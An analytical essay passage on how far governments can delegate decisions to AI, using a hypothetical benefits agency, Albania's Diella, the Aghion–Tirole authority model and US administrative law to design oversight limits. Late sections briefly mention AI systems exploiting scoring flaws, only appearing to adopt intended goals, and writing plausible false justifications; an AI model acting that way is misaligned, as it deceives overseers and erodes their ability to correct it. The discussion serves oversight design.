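With existing institutions, one check can make up for another. A central bank's reasoning may be hard to follow, but its governor still has to testify to legislators, who have economists to advise them, and politicians can appoint a different governor. Rost argues that legitimacy, accountability and non-domination all depend on people being able to judge the institution's work independently. If the gap in ability between AI and people becomes so large that people cannot do this, all three fail together.

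Suppose the agency's system makes 1,000 wrong decisions a year, and an official, an appeal panel and an auditor each examine all of them and each miss 10%. About one error will get past all three if their misses are unrelated, but 100 will if they all miss the same errors because none of them can detect that kind of mistake.

Rost thinks institutional design can repair two of the failures. One is that an AI with a limited mandate tends to gain more power, because legislatures hand successful systems more work, crises justify exceptions, and the mandate's boundaries are vague. He suggests constitutional limits on what legislatures can hand over, rules for crises written in advance, and an independent body to rule on boundaries. The other is dependence on a single system, which a government could avoid by using several that check each other.

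His reasoning is strongest as a warning about checks that only look independent. His claim that these checks fail together under a radical gap is nearly true by definition, because he calls a gap radical once overseers can no longer judge the system well enough for the checks to work. He answers a related charge of circularity by pointing to the mixed results for existing institutions. Those results show that not everything fails his conditions, but they don't show that any real system will create a radical gap.

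The two repairs also look less secure than he suggests. A body that rules on whether an AI has exceeded its mandate has to understand what the AI did, and in the imagined case people can no longer do that. Several AI systems can check each other, but people still need a way to know which to believe when the systems disagree, and to notice when they share a flaw. However, checking a result is often much easier than producing it. An official can see that a system misread a payslip without following its reasoning. For the agency's ordinary claims, overseers are more likely to lack time and access than intelligence.

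### The case for the more accurate decision

The opposing case begins with the harm that human decisions do now. A US study found that one judge granted asylum to 5% of applicants and another to 88%, although the cases were randomly allocated. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, whose work Tasioulas discusses, call such unwanted variation noise. It arises because judges differ in overall severity, react differently to particular kinds of case, and are influenced by irrelevant circumstances such as a football team's defeat at the weekend. Human decisions are also often biased, meaning that they err consistently in one direction.

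Delay can deny people their rights as surely as a wrong decision can. Tasioulas puts the backlog of court cases at 30 million in India and 80 to 100 million in Brazil, and cites an OECD estimate that only 46% of the world's population lives under the protection of the law. Richard Susskind, a writer on legal technology, argues that AI could make it affordable for people to use their legal rights, and that it doesn't need to reason the way judges do. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, would accept AI judges once a panel of expert lawyers found their judgments at least as persuasive as those of human judges. He cares about the result, and values a judge's sense of responsibility only as a means to it. The same reasoning, applied to whole governments, is the case for handing power to AI that shares human values.

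Suppose the agency's officials get 3% of claims wrong and the system gets 1% wrong. Keeping the decisions with officials would mean 2,000 more wrong decisions a year. If being judged by a person is supposed to benefit claimants, they should at least be able to give it up for a faster and more accurate answer.

This is a strong argument, and I think nothing above defeats it for routine claims, but it needs three qualifications. First, a consistent system can still be inaccurate. The payslip error would treat 3,000 claimants wrongly in the same way. Second, Sunstein's point that identical code gives identical answers fits a fixed formula better than a language model, which may answer the same file differently on two runs. Third, advocates of automation sometimes simplify the decision to suit the tool. Tasioulas objects that Sunstein compares judges and algorithms at predicting whether a defendant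 will flee or reoffend, although bail also depends on the gravity of the charge, the evidence and the effect on dependants. Where the law allows several acceptable answers, some variation may reflect real differences of judgment, but it is hard to believe that this explains a range from 5% to 88%.

Stern, a judge on the New South Wales Court of Appeal, writes in *Commentary on John Tasioulas, The Rule of Algorithm* (2024) that most jurisdictions want AI to improve access to justice and administration but hold that, for now, it should not replace judicial decisions.

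### What claimants would accept

Public opinion bears directly on preference limits, and it can show whether people who understand the trade-off still want a person to decide. The psychologist Mandeep Dhami, whom Tasioulas quotes, says offenders she has worked with prefer a human judge even knowing the judge might make more errors, though she disagrees with them. Her remark includes no sample size or question wording, so it cannot show how common the preference is. People facing prison may also think differently from people claiming a benefit.

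The agency could ask its own claimants whether they would rather a person or a computer decided their claim. The survey would be more useful if it stated the error rate and the wait for each, so that claimants knew what they would give up by choosing either, and varied these figures at random between respondents. It would also be better to ask before claimants know their result, since a refusal may change how they feel about whoever refused them. Offering claimants a real choice would show more than a survey. If 5% asked for a person, reading their 5,000 files would take 2,500 hours and cost £75,000 a year.

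If most people are happy with machine decisions, there is less reason to prefer human decision-makers. But their acceptance does not determine what the agency owes everyone else, and each claimant still has the right to challenge a decision.

### Sorting the agency's decisions

Too many US state leaders ask how to use AI before asking whether to use it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026). The arguments above suggest that the agency should work through these questions in order for each function.

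1. Does the decision set the rules or aims, or determine who controls the system? If so, people decide.
2. Does it blame or punish someone, or have serious effects and turn on a judgment about which reasonable people differ? If so, people decide.
3. Is the system at least as accurate as officials, including on unusual files? If not, officials keep the task for now, and the agency tests again when the system changes.
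4. Could a mistake seriously harm the claimant? If so, the system may decide, but a person must be able to reopen the case and change the result.
5. If the function reaches this point, the agency may automate it.

| Function | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Setting who qualifies and how much they receive | People decide | Accuracy gives nobody the right to make the law |
| Choosing, configuring and stopping the system | People decide | Otherwise nobody controls its power over claimants |
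| Finding fraud and imposing penalties | People decide | Someone should answer to the person they condemn |
| Deciding whether hardship excuses a missed deadline | People decide | The answer requires weighing values, and a refusal can be ruinous |
| Refusing or cutting a benefit under a clear rule | People can reopen | Accuracy and speed matter most, but claimants may know facts the system lacks |
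| Recovering an overpayment | People can reopen | The error may be the agency's, and repayment can cause hardship |
| Granting a claim in full | Automate | Delay harms the claimant, and sampling can catch mistakes |
| Booking appointments and sending reminders | Automate | Errors are minor and easy to correct |

Tasioulas describes three duties that a right to a human decision might impose: a ban on automated decisions, an appeal to a person, and a chance to opt out beforehand. The ban corresponds to the decisions people must make, and the appeal to those they must be able to reopen. An opt-out suits claimants who strongly prefer that a person decide, and the agency could offer it for any decision about their claim.

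Leaving the second question to people harms some claimants if the system is better at recognising fraud. Suppose officials consider 2,000 suspected cases a year and wrongly accuse 5% of these claimants, while the system would wrongly accuse 1%. Leaving the decision to officials then means 80 more false accusations a year. The agency can reduce that number by requiring a second official to examine every case in which the system finds no fraud. The system is then used only to protect claimants, and a person still answers for each accusation. Whether officials make good use of such warnings is an empirical question.

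When a case is reopened, someone with the file and the power to change the result must decide it afresh. Some claimants will never ask for this, perhaps because they are ill or don't know that they can, so officials should also reopen a random sample of cases. The agency should wait to cut a benefit until the time for a challenge has passed, because losing the benefit could lead to an eviction that a later correction may not undo.

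The cost is manageable. Suppose 6,000 claims a year involve a penalty or a difficult judgment, the system refuses another 30,000, and a fifth of those refused ask for a person to decide instead. Officials would then decide 12,000 claims a year. At an hour each, that would cost £360,000 and use 12,000 of the 16,000 hours that the agency's ten officials have. Reading every file would take 50,000 hours.

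A government can judge each function separately and still automate too much overall. Tasioulas suggests that people may have a right to live in a society that reserves enough important decisions for humans, even if no particular decision has to be among them. Rost worries about legislatures that hand over one function after another, each time with good reason and full authority. Since no single agency can see the total, the legislature should keep a list of what every agency has automated and review the whole list before allowing more automation.

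## Identifying what institutions add that capable machines do not

An official who decides a case brings judgment, sympathy and a willingness to answer for the result. The agency adds records, rules that outlast the people who wrote them, a budget for compensation, and separate offices that can overrule each other. A more capable replacement for the official doesn't supply what the agency adds.

*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) cites a field evaluation of a model that helped a tax department find bogus firms. Inspectors confirmed that firms the model flagged did not exist. The department still followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for acting on the warnings, a problem that a more accurate model would not have fixed.

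Institutions make binding promises, settle conflicts over values, determine who is liable, gather knowledge and consent, and correct mistakes. More intelligent machines could take over some of these functions much more fully than others.

### Making promises that bind

A promise from someone powerful is worth little if they can break it whenever that suits them. Douglass North and Barry Weingast examined this problem in their 1989 article *Constitutions and Commitment*. England's Stuart kings had forced their subjects to lend them money and often failed to repay it on time, and nobody could make them pay. After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament controlled taxation and the crown could no longer change the terms of a loan alone. Lenders had more reason to trust the crown's promises because it could no longer break them at will, so the government could borrow far more than before.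 Economic historians dispute how much of the later fall in interest rates came from the constitutional change.

Intelligence cannot replace this. A cleverer king would have been just as free to default, and better at choosing the moment.

Suppose the benefits agency promises not to penalise claimants who report an overpayment within a month. People will come forward only if they believe it. Bullock and colleagues expect AI to improve commitment devices such as smart contracts, which are programs that carry out agreed terms automatically. The agency could use one to keep voluntary reports away from its fraud investigators. But the promise isn't binding if a director can quietly change the setting next year. It becomes credible when any change needs the consent of a separate body and claimants can find out about it. AI also creates a new way to break promises by accident, because a supplier's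 update may change how the system treats voluntary reports without anyone at the agency deciding that it should.

### Settling conflicts of value

Suppose the agency has £1 million left at the end of the year. It could give £100 each to 10,000 claimants, or £2,000 each to 500 families who are behind on their rent. An AI system could forecast how many evictions each choice would prevent, and it might find a third option that everyone prefers. Bullock and colleagues suggest that AI agents could make bargaining so easy that people reach detailed agreements where governments now impose all-or-nothing rules.

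Some people who accept the same forecasts will still disagree about what to do, because they differ on whether a small benefit for many outweighs a large one for a few. A legislature ends the dispute by voting. The losing side usually complies because it had a say and may win next time. It would have neither a say nor a chance to win later if a machine announced the same answer. Bullock and colleagues worry that AI may lack the ethical nuance to handle competing values. Better systems might overcome that, but the losing side could still reasonably ask who chose the values the system applied.

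Institutions also leave some conflicts only partly settled, and automation can disrupt this. Human drivers often roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, which is illegal but mostly tolerated by police. Tesla's driving software learned the habit from human drivers, which led to a 2022 recall by the US road safety regulator. The agency might have a similar rule that claimants must report a change of income within seven days, which officials enforce only after three weeks. Software that enforced the written rule would penalise thousands of people whom nobody meant to punish. Bullock and colleagues point out that this could push legislatures to rewrite outdated laws. Until they do, the system's configuration determines how strictly the rule is enforced, without anyone having voted on it.

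### Holding someone liable

Liability gives people a reason to take care beforehand and gives victims a way to seek redress afterwards. An institution can establish in advance who is liable, and can still pay compensation after the official who made the mistake has retired. Bullock and colleagues think an organisation can answer for its AI agents much as it answers for its staff, but they see two difficulties. The law cannot punish an AI system as it punishes a person, which weakens deterrence. And if many agencies use the same underlying model, one flaw can cause harm in all of them at once, while each overseer sees only their own agency. A more intelligent system would probably make fewer mistakes, but it would be no easier to deter.

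Albania's case illustrates how giving an AI system the title of an office can affect liability. On 11 September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama announced a cabinet that included Diella, an AI-generated minister, to oversee all public procurement (bne IntelliNews, *Albania names world's first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet*, 2025). Diella was previously a virtual assistant on the government's online services portal.

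The legal documents gave Diella far less authority than the announcement did. The president's decree of 12 September, which appointed Rama, also made him responsible for setting up and running Diella. The list of new ministers three days later did not include Diella, as Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government* explains, and the Albanian Government's account of the cabinet mentions Diella only beside Rama's name. Diella therefore held no legal power of its own, and Rama was accountable for it.

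There is also little sign that Diella held real authority. A month after the announcement, DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) found no evidence that Diella made decisions. It still gave simple answers on the portal, and the government had released no details of its training data, code or who supervised it. Euronews Albania's *Rama Clarifies the Role of Virtual Minister Diella* quotes Rama as saying, "Diella does not make decisions — we decide for her!"

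Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the relevant parts of the decrees. The court refused on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026), an Albanian news report on the judgment, says the court considers Diella a platform that has no legal personality and cannot act independently. A technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power, and responsibility for anything done through AI stays with the official or body that holds the power. The court also wants public bodies that use AI to have a clear legal basis, human oversight and the ability to suspend a system when someone may have tampered with its data, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026).

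The majority did not decide whether the government may call an AI system a minister. It held that the decrees were not general rules of the kind it can review, and that the members of parliament had no standing to bring a dispute about the division of powers. Two dissenting judges would have decided the question. They thought that a minister must be a natural person who carries political and legal responsibility, and that presenting Diella as a minister is more than a matter of image.

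The ruling makes formal authority clear, but it can't guarantee real authority. An official who signed Diella's ranking of bids without reading it would be liable for a choice the software made.

Two other disputes also concern the people behind Diella. The actor Anila Bisha, whose face and voice the avatar uses, says she agreed to be a portal assistant, not a minister. She has sued the government and Rama for €1 million. A court in Tirana refused to suspend Diella immediately but let the case go ahead, according to Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026). Prosecutors are also investigating the state agency that built Diella because they suspect officials rigged 19 procurements worth about €59 million, as Newsit's *Σκάνδαλο στην Αλβανία* (2026) reports. According to the investigative network *OCCRP*, as summarised by the Albanian site 24-ore, Diella's own development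 is not among the suspect tenders and no court has convicted anyone so far. Even so, a program that cannot take bribes offers little protection if the people who choose its data can be bribed. Rama was still promoting Diella at the UN General Assembly on 25 September 2026, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026).

### Gathering knowledge and consent

Governments need information that only the people affected can give them, and they need those people's consent to govern. Greater intelligence helps a lot with getting the information. For example, a system that reads every claim might notice that a new form confuses people who are paid weekly, long before a minister hears of it. Intelligence helps much less with consent, because correctly guessing what someone would agree to is not the same as getting their agreement.

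The distinction matters for "digital twins", AI models of individual citizens that predict their views and might vote for them. Bullock and colleagues think it would be reasonable to let a twin act as a proxy if it represented someone's interests in 99% of cases. But at 99% accuracy, the twins of 100,000 claimants would cast 1,000 wrong votes. If the claimants favoured a proposal by 50,400 to 49,600, as few as 401 errors in the same direction would defeat it. The evidence also falls well short of showing 99% accuracy. In the 2024 simulations that Bullock and colleagues describe, language models were fairly consistent on simple ballots when the voting method gave proportional weight to different views. That supports using them to estimate results for a group, but it is little evidence that they can predict any one person's vote. Bullock and colleagues also ask whether people who hand their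 participation to a proxy give up something valuable in itself.

AI can instead help people work out their own views together. The best-known experiment is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024. Small groups of people in Britain wrote their opinions on a public question. A language model drafted a statement for the group, the members criticised it, and the model revised it. Participants tended to prefer the model's statements to ones written by human mediators, and the groups ended up less divided. But nothing depended on the outcome, so no one had a reason to manipulate the process.

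Public use is a harder test. *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* (Weyl, Evans and White, 2026) describes Taiwan's experience with Pol.is, software that groups participants by opinion and finds statements that win support across the groups. Activists used such tools to help calm the crisis over a trade deal with China in 2014, and the government later adopted the practice. Community Notes, which adds context to posts on the social network X, similarly publishes a note more readily when people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Weyl and colleagues report that these notes roughly halve resharing of the posts they appear on. The Taiwanese example lacks a measured effect on behaviour like this one, but the notes only correct posts, and a benefits policy involves more than facts. Weyl also promotes tools of this kind in his own work. In all these cases the software finds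 common ground and people still decide what to do with it. A statement with broad support can also leave out a small group with the most at stake, such as claimants with a rare disability.

AI-written submissions create problems for institutions that learn what people want by counting the submissions they receive. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, had a program write and submit 1,001 comments to a US federal consultation on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. He stopped once they made up more than half of all the comments, and then withdrew them. People who later saw a sample did no better than chance at identifying the program's comments. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner (2023) sent thousands of emails to US state legislators, some written by students and some by an early language model, and the legislators replied to the model's emails almost as often as to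 the students'. Both were experiments, so they measure how easily machine-written messages pass as genuine, not how common they are. Both also used models far weaker than today's.

The agency needs to know how many people hold a view, whether or not they used AI to express it. Detecting AI text would be the wrong remedy even if it worked, because a claimant who writes poorly may use AI to say exactly what they mean. Weyl and colleagues recommend "personhood credentials", which would let someone prove that they are a unique human without revealing who they are. These would stop one person from posing as a thousand, though they wouldn't stop a company from paying a thousand people to comment. The agency could also invite a random sample of claimants to comment, which would make the volume of uninvited submissions much less important.

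### Correcting errors through appeal and opposition

Appeals work because the person who lost has a motive to find the mistake and someone else has a duty to respond. Opposition parties, journalists and losing bidders have a similar motive to find mistakes in policies and contracts. A more capable system makes fewer errors, but it cannot replace people who gain from exposing the ones that remain, particularly if its designers don't know those errors exist.

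The investigation in Albania shows why people who complain about public tenders need protection. In August 2025, according to OCCRP, men using a car with a police siren seized a technology entrepreneur, put a hood over his head and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew his company's complaints about more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. Prosecutors suspect that the group that profited from the tenders organised the attack. Even if a system analysed bids perfectly, people would still need to be able to complain safely about what officials did next.

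Having several decision-makers also helps. Elinor Ostrom studied "polycentric" arrangements, in which many decision-making bodies overlap and act partly independently. Her work on American police forces and shared water supplies challenged the belief that merging small bodies into one large one makes them work better. Smaller bodies know local conditions, and they can try different rules and learn from each other's failures.

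Suppose a payslip error in the agency's system causes 3,000 wrongful refusals among 100,000 claims, raising the refusal rate from 30% to 33%. If every office uses the same system, the increase may look like a change in who is applying. If three equal regions use different systems and only one has the error, that region refuses 33% of claims while the others refuse 30%. The difference makes the error easier to notice, and about 1,000 people are wrongly refused instead of 3,000. In return, the agency has to manage three contracts and accept some inconsistency between regions. The benefit disappears if the three suppliers all build on the same model.

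AI makes appeals easier to write, which strengthens them but also strains the offices that hear them. If a fifth of the 30,000 refused claimants ask for a person to decide, the agency's officials have enough time. If free AI assistants lead all of them to ask, officials need 36,000 hours a year for these and their other cases, but have only 16,000. The agency would do better to group the appeals by what they allege than to charge a fee or shorten the deadline, which would shut out the people who most need to appeal. It can treat 3,000 appeals about payslips as one problem, correct it once, and reopen every affected case.

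### When the state or everyone else becomes too strong

All five functions depend on a rough balance between the state and the people it governs. Bullock and colleagues draw their account of this balance from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where the state is strong enough to enforce rules and provide services, and society is strong enough to restrain the state. Bullock and colleagues define artificial general intelligence as AI that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults on a wide range of cognitive tasks. Such AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side.

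On one side is a "despotic Leviathan", a state that society can no longer check. Governments have always found it expensive to watch everyone, and AI removes much of that cost, for example by analysing every camera feed in real time. On the other side is an "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to govern. Companies, criminals and ordinary citizens could use AI to build financial structures and false identities too intricate for officials to follow. Private organisations run largely by AI could also outperform public ones and draw loyalty away from them. Digital payments have already had both kinds of effect. They helped governments see transactions that cash had hidden, but cryptocurrencies then gave people new ways to launder money.

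Bullock and colleagues examine the danger at three levels of government. *Individual officials* now mostly use AI to gather data or support their decisions. With much more capable systems, agencies would give most tasks to "artificial bureaucrats" and leave officials to supervise them. This could make government fairer. For example, US tax authorities audit many low-income families who claim a particular tax credit, partly because crude software can process their simple returns. Better software could examine the complicated returns of the rich. But officials have their own motives and loyalties, and it is unclear whether AI agents would reliably have them. Officials can refuse to carry out unlawful orders, so replacing them would also remove a restraint on government.

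At the level of *organisations*, authority moves from officials who meet the public to the few people who design and control the system. A single vast system could do the work of a whole agency, or AI agents could staff the agency's separate offices. The second arrangement may be little safer if every office runs copies of the same model under the same administrator, because a claimant may then gain very little by appealing from one office to another. Bullock and colleagues regard this centralisation of control as perhaps the most important concern, and it arises even if the AI does exactly what its controllers want.

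Democratic processes could become more responsive if citizens used AI to take part more often. But a system that drafts the proposals, ranks them and collects the reactions would also set the agenda, and elected representatives might end up supervising it instead of representing voters. Whoever controlled the system could then influence the process meant to restrain them.

The argument describes possible mechanisms but does not estimate how likely either outcome is. It is also hard to test, since almost any change in the state's power could count as movement towards one edge. Bullock and colleagues also go too far in places, as when they write that good government would "essentially demand" widespread automation once AI does tasks better and more cheaply. People should keep some decisions for reasons other than results.

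Still, existing systems show that both problems are real and that a country can face them together. India's biometric identity system covers more than 1.3 billion people and has helped the government pay benefits directly to them. Weyl and colleagues report that the system has also denied food rations and pensions to some of the poorest people by failing to recognise them. The state became much more capable, but the people it failed had too little power to make it correct the mistake. They also report that in 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable models, and that the company disabled the models for every customer within hours. A foreign agency that ran its drafting system on one of those models would have been unable to process claims the next day, despite its power over the claimants.

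A remedy for one danger can make another worse. Suppose criminals use AI to submit 20,000 false claims to the agency. It could monitor every claimant's bank account and location, which would catch most of the fraud but put 100,000 people under permanent state surveillance. Or it could ask for a credential that proves each claimant is a real person who has applied only once. That would stop invented claimants without the surveillance, but some real people would fail the check, so the agency would need officials who can verify them another way.

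## Setting how much an AI system may decide

Once the benefits agency has chosen which decisions to hand over, it has to state how much authority the system has over them. If nobody settles this in advance, the system's authority will depend on how closely officials check its drafts, and they have good reason to check less as the drafts improve. Aghion and Tirole's model of formal and real authority shows how much control can shift this way without anyone choosing it.

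### Why better drafts get less checking

In the model, a principal has the right to decide and an agent makes proposals. At the agency, the principal is the official who signs and the agent is the AI system. The official works out the best decision with probability E, which depends on the official's effort, and the system does so with probability e. An official who succeeds makes that decision. Otherwise, the official signs whatever the system proposes, which suits the official with probability α. If neither succeeds, the case stays undecided.

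The system has real authority when it has a proposal and the official doesn't know enough to disagree. The share of decisions where this happens is (1 − E)e.

Let a suitable decision be worth B to the official and an unsuitable one nothing. If the cost of effort rises with its square, the official's expected payoff is

EB + (1 − E)eαB − cE²/2

where c sets how costly effort is. Raising E slightly replaces an average payoff of αeB with B, at a marginal cost of cE. The official does best where the gain equals the cost, (1 − αe)B = cE, which gives

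E = (1 − αe)B/c

Now take α = 0.9 and B/c = 1, and let a new version of the system raise e from 0.5 to 0.95.

| | Old version (e = 0.5) | New version (e = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| Official knows the answer and decides (E) | 55% | 14.5% |
| Official signs the system's proposal, (1 − E)e | 23% | 81% |
| Neither knows, and the case stays undecided | 23% | 4% |
| Unsuitable proposals that the official signs | 2% | 8% |
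| Official's gross payoff, as a share of B | 0.75 | 0.88 |

The official has lost most of their real authority but is better off. The gain is even larger after subtracting the official's effort, from 0.60 to 0.87. Nobody objects because the official has less work and the director sees more cases decided well. But the official now signs nearly four times as many unsuitable proposals, which doesn't show in the total because so few cases stay undecided.

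About 99% of the agency's drafts are right, which is better than this. But with α at 0.99, the official's best effort drops further, to about 0.06.

The calculation treats e as given, whereas Aghion and Tirole's human subordinates raise it by working harder when they expect less interference. In their version with several subordinates, an official who supervises two equally good systems puts half as much effort into each as into a single system. They conclude that a well-run firm always overloads its managers somewhat to encourage subordinates to work harder. An agency that overloads the officials who supervise its software loses control without getting more effort from the software.

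### What the model leaves out

In the model, α is constant and officials know its value. If an update to the AI system lowered α from 0.9 to 0.7 and nobody noticed, officials would make the same effort as before, and the share of decisions in which they sign an unsuitable proposal would rise from 8% to 24%. Had they known about the change, they would have more than doubled their effort.

With a human agent, α is below 1 because the agent has their own interests, such as a project that would help their career. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the mismatch in an artificial agent instead to the fact that nobody can write down the principal's objective completely, and that the agent may act on information the principal never sees and would have rejected. An official can guess what an ambitious colleague wants, but would find it much harder to guess which part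 of the benefits law is missing from a system's instructions.

The model also gives an unsuitable decision a value of zero, although such a decision can do serious harm. If the harm is five times the good a suitable decision does, an official who fully accounts for this should raise E from 0.145 to 0.62. If it is more than nine times, the official should never sign a proposal they can't judge. Rare disasters are an even bigger problem for the calculation, because an official can't weigh a harm that has never happened and that nobody has estimated.

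Lastly, only the principal receives the payoff. An official who signs a wrongful refusal doesn't lose the rent money, so they may have no reason to put in more effort. On the table's figures, the better system leaves officials and claimants worse off overall if each unsuitable decision harms claimants by more than about twice what a suitable one is worth. That threshold rises to 4.5 times if the official's saved effort counts as a gain. The person who signs therefore shouldn't decide how much checking is enough.

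### What administrative law teaches

Legislatures faced a similar problem when they created agencies that knew more about railways or air pollution than any legislator or judge. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) draws lessons from US administrative law for handing decisions to AI. The paper is short, Caputo calls it preliminary, and it is about using AI to govern AI, but benefits agencies are closer to what administrative law usually covers.

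One lesson is that mandates should expressly state the important powers they grant. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, but this has been a loose limit on what Congress may hand over, and in 2025 the Supreme Court declined to revive a stricter version. Courts also expect Congress to be explicit when it delegates a question of major importance. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes an early mandate that wasn't explicit enough. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to deal with unfair railway rates, and the commission began setting rates. In 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never expressly given it that power, which Congress did only in 1906.

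Procedural checks help when overseers cannot judge the substance of a decision. A court may not know whether a pollution limit is right, but it can check that the agency considered the whole record and gave its true reasons, not ones invented afterwards. Judges are often in the position of Aghion and Tirole's uninformed principal. While the Supreme Court was considering *Chevron*, a 1984 case about emissions, Justice John Paul Stevens said, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." The case led courts to defer to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024, and Caputo takes this as a judgment that agencies had too much freedom to interpret their own powers.

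Agencies must also invite comments before they make a rule. The benefits agency could publish the proposed terms of its delegation and ask claimants where the system is likely to make mistakes.

These protections take a lot of time and work. Caputo reports in the later article that a recent change to one US limit on fine-particle pollution took three years, drew 700,000 comments and needed a 200-page preamble. He argues that procedure has itself made government hard to understand. An agency could not keep up with its software updates if it followed the full procedure for each one.

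### Where the comparison with agencies fails

Delegation between people relies on much that nobody writes down. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that subordinates pick up their organisation's purposes through training and conversation, and that a manager can ask whether they understand why something matters. People have to state these purposes to an AI agent in advance, in a form they can check later. For example, a new official learns within weeks that colleagues are lenient when a claimant in hospital sends a form late, but an AI system needs an explicit instruction to be lenient in such cases.

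*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) notes that an AI agent may also change after authority has been delegated to it. Agencies staffed by people change too, but rarely overnight without the staff noticing.

Sanctions lose much of their effect as well. Rost observes that replacing a central bank's leaders has no equivalent when the agent isn't a person. He also warns that a very capable system may understand its overseers far better than they understand it, the reverse of what monitoring requires. The benefits agency is nowhere near that point in using AI for payslips. It could come closer if it let a system plan the agency's budget or advise on which of the system's own errors to investigate.

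Requiring reasons is also a weaker check on a language model than on an official. An official has to put some effort into writing a plausible justification for a bad decision and may feel guilty about it, while a model can very easily produce one for either outcome. In the later article, Caputo accepts that such explanations may even cite evidence that isn't in the file.

In other ways machines are easier to oversee than officials. The agency can run a system on thousands of old claims before giving it any authority, or give it the same file twice with one fact changed, and it can't do either with an official. Caputo hopes that training will eventually align a system's objectives with the law more reliably than pay and promotion align those of officials. He also lists ways training goes wrong. For example, a system may exploit flaws in how trainers score it, or only appear to have adopted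 the intended goals. Until someone can verify that a system's objectives match the law, the agency has to rely on tests and on the terms of the delegation.

### Scope

The agency should begin by listing what the system may do and leave everything else to people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an agent's authority as four kinds of rights, which make a useful checklist. The system might have *access to data* such as payslips and the claim form, but not to a claimant's social media. It might be allowed to *infer* a claimant's monthly income, but not whether the claimant is likely to be dishonest. Its *tools* could include the letter template and the appointment calendar. Its *actions* could include granting a claim, but not changing the rules that define one.

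The list should also cover who draws up the options. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers still sign off. When a mediator picks one of three settlements drafted by the system, the system has already excluded every other settlement, so the mediator needs the right to write a fourth.

Courts no longer defer to agencies' readings of their own powers, which suggests that the system also shouldn't decide whether a case is within its scope. If it may refuse claims "under a clear rule" and also judges which rules are clear, it sets the limits of its own authority. The agency can define the scope by facts that others can check, such as which section of the law applies and whether the claimant has mentioned illness. When the system passes work to other AI agents, none of them should receive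 more authority than it has. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* includes this condition in its theory.

### Size of the stakes

According to Caputo, US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them as high-impact. Officials can use this label to tell which systems need more care, but not which decisions they should read.

The benefits agency can estimate when an official should decide a case. Having an official read a file for half an hour costs £15. If 1% of the system's refusals are wrong and a careful official would catch half of those errors, reading 200 refusals costs £3,000 and saves one claimant from a wrongful refusal. Even counting only money, it is worth having an official decide when more than £3,000 is at stake. That threshold doubles to £6,000 if officials would catch only a quarter of the errors, and halves to £1,500 if the system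 is wrong twice as often.

The threshold also has to fit the time officials have. Deciding the fraud, hardship and reopened cases already takes 12,000 of the 16,000 hours the agency's officials have. If 2,000 refusals a year are above £3,000, reading them takes another 1,000 hours, which leaves 3,000. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) raises the same constraint for AI agents in general. An organisation needs to know how many agents one expert can oversee without tiring or making too many errors, and more critical tasks may justify closer oversight at a higher cost.

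A limit on each claim doesn't stop many small mistakes from adding up. The payslip error could wrongly refuse 3,000 people, none of whom claimed more than £3,000. The terms should also limit the total. Suppose the agency handles 2,000 claims a week and normally refuses 30% of them. The system could lose its authority to refuse claims whenever the weekly rate reaches 33%, until someone explains the increase. Chance alone would trigger this about once in eleven years, while the payslip error would trigger it in about half of all weeks. A change in who is applying could also trigger it, so staff should investigate before concluding that the system has failed.

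### Reversibility

Aghion and Tirole use the term "contingent delegation" for an arrangement between keeping a decision and giving it away. The agent acts without prior approval, and the principal can overrule the agent afterwards. Reversing a decision is a burden, so the principal does it only when the loss from a bad decision would be greater than that burden. Their political example is a president, whom a legislature can remove only by impeachment.

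When an AI system can refuse claims, the option to reopen them protects claimants only if a wrong refusal can be reversed easily and with little harm. For people who already receive a benefit, the agency can limit the harm by delaying any cut until the time for a challenge has passed. New claimants have no payment to continue, so the agency has to reopen their cases quickly.

Mistaken grants are different because most claimants will have spent the money. Recovering £60 may cause hardship and takes two hours of an official's time, which also costs £60, so the agency should let small mistakes in the claimant's favour stand.

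| Decision | What the system may do | When an official must decide | When the decision takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granting a claim in full | Decide | Only if a check finds a problem | The same day |
| Refusing a new claim | Decide | More than £3,000 is at stake | At once, with any reopened case decided within a week |
| Cutting a benefit | Decide | More than £3,000 is at stake | After the time for a challenge has passed |
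| Recovering an overpayment | Decide | The claimant reports hardship | After the time for a challenge has passed |
| Finding fraud | Warn that a suspicion looks unfounded | Always | When an official has signed |

These limits need to be in the software as well as the manual, so that the system can't exceed them by mistake.

### The duty to give reasons

An official who cannot judge a proposal sometimes still has power over it. Aghion and Tirole note that, if one option would do real harm, the principal can withhold approval until the agent supplies information that rules that option out. This works only with information the principal can verify, which they call hard information. A bare recommendation is soft information, and the official can only guess how much to trust it.

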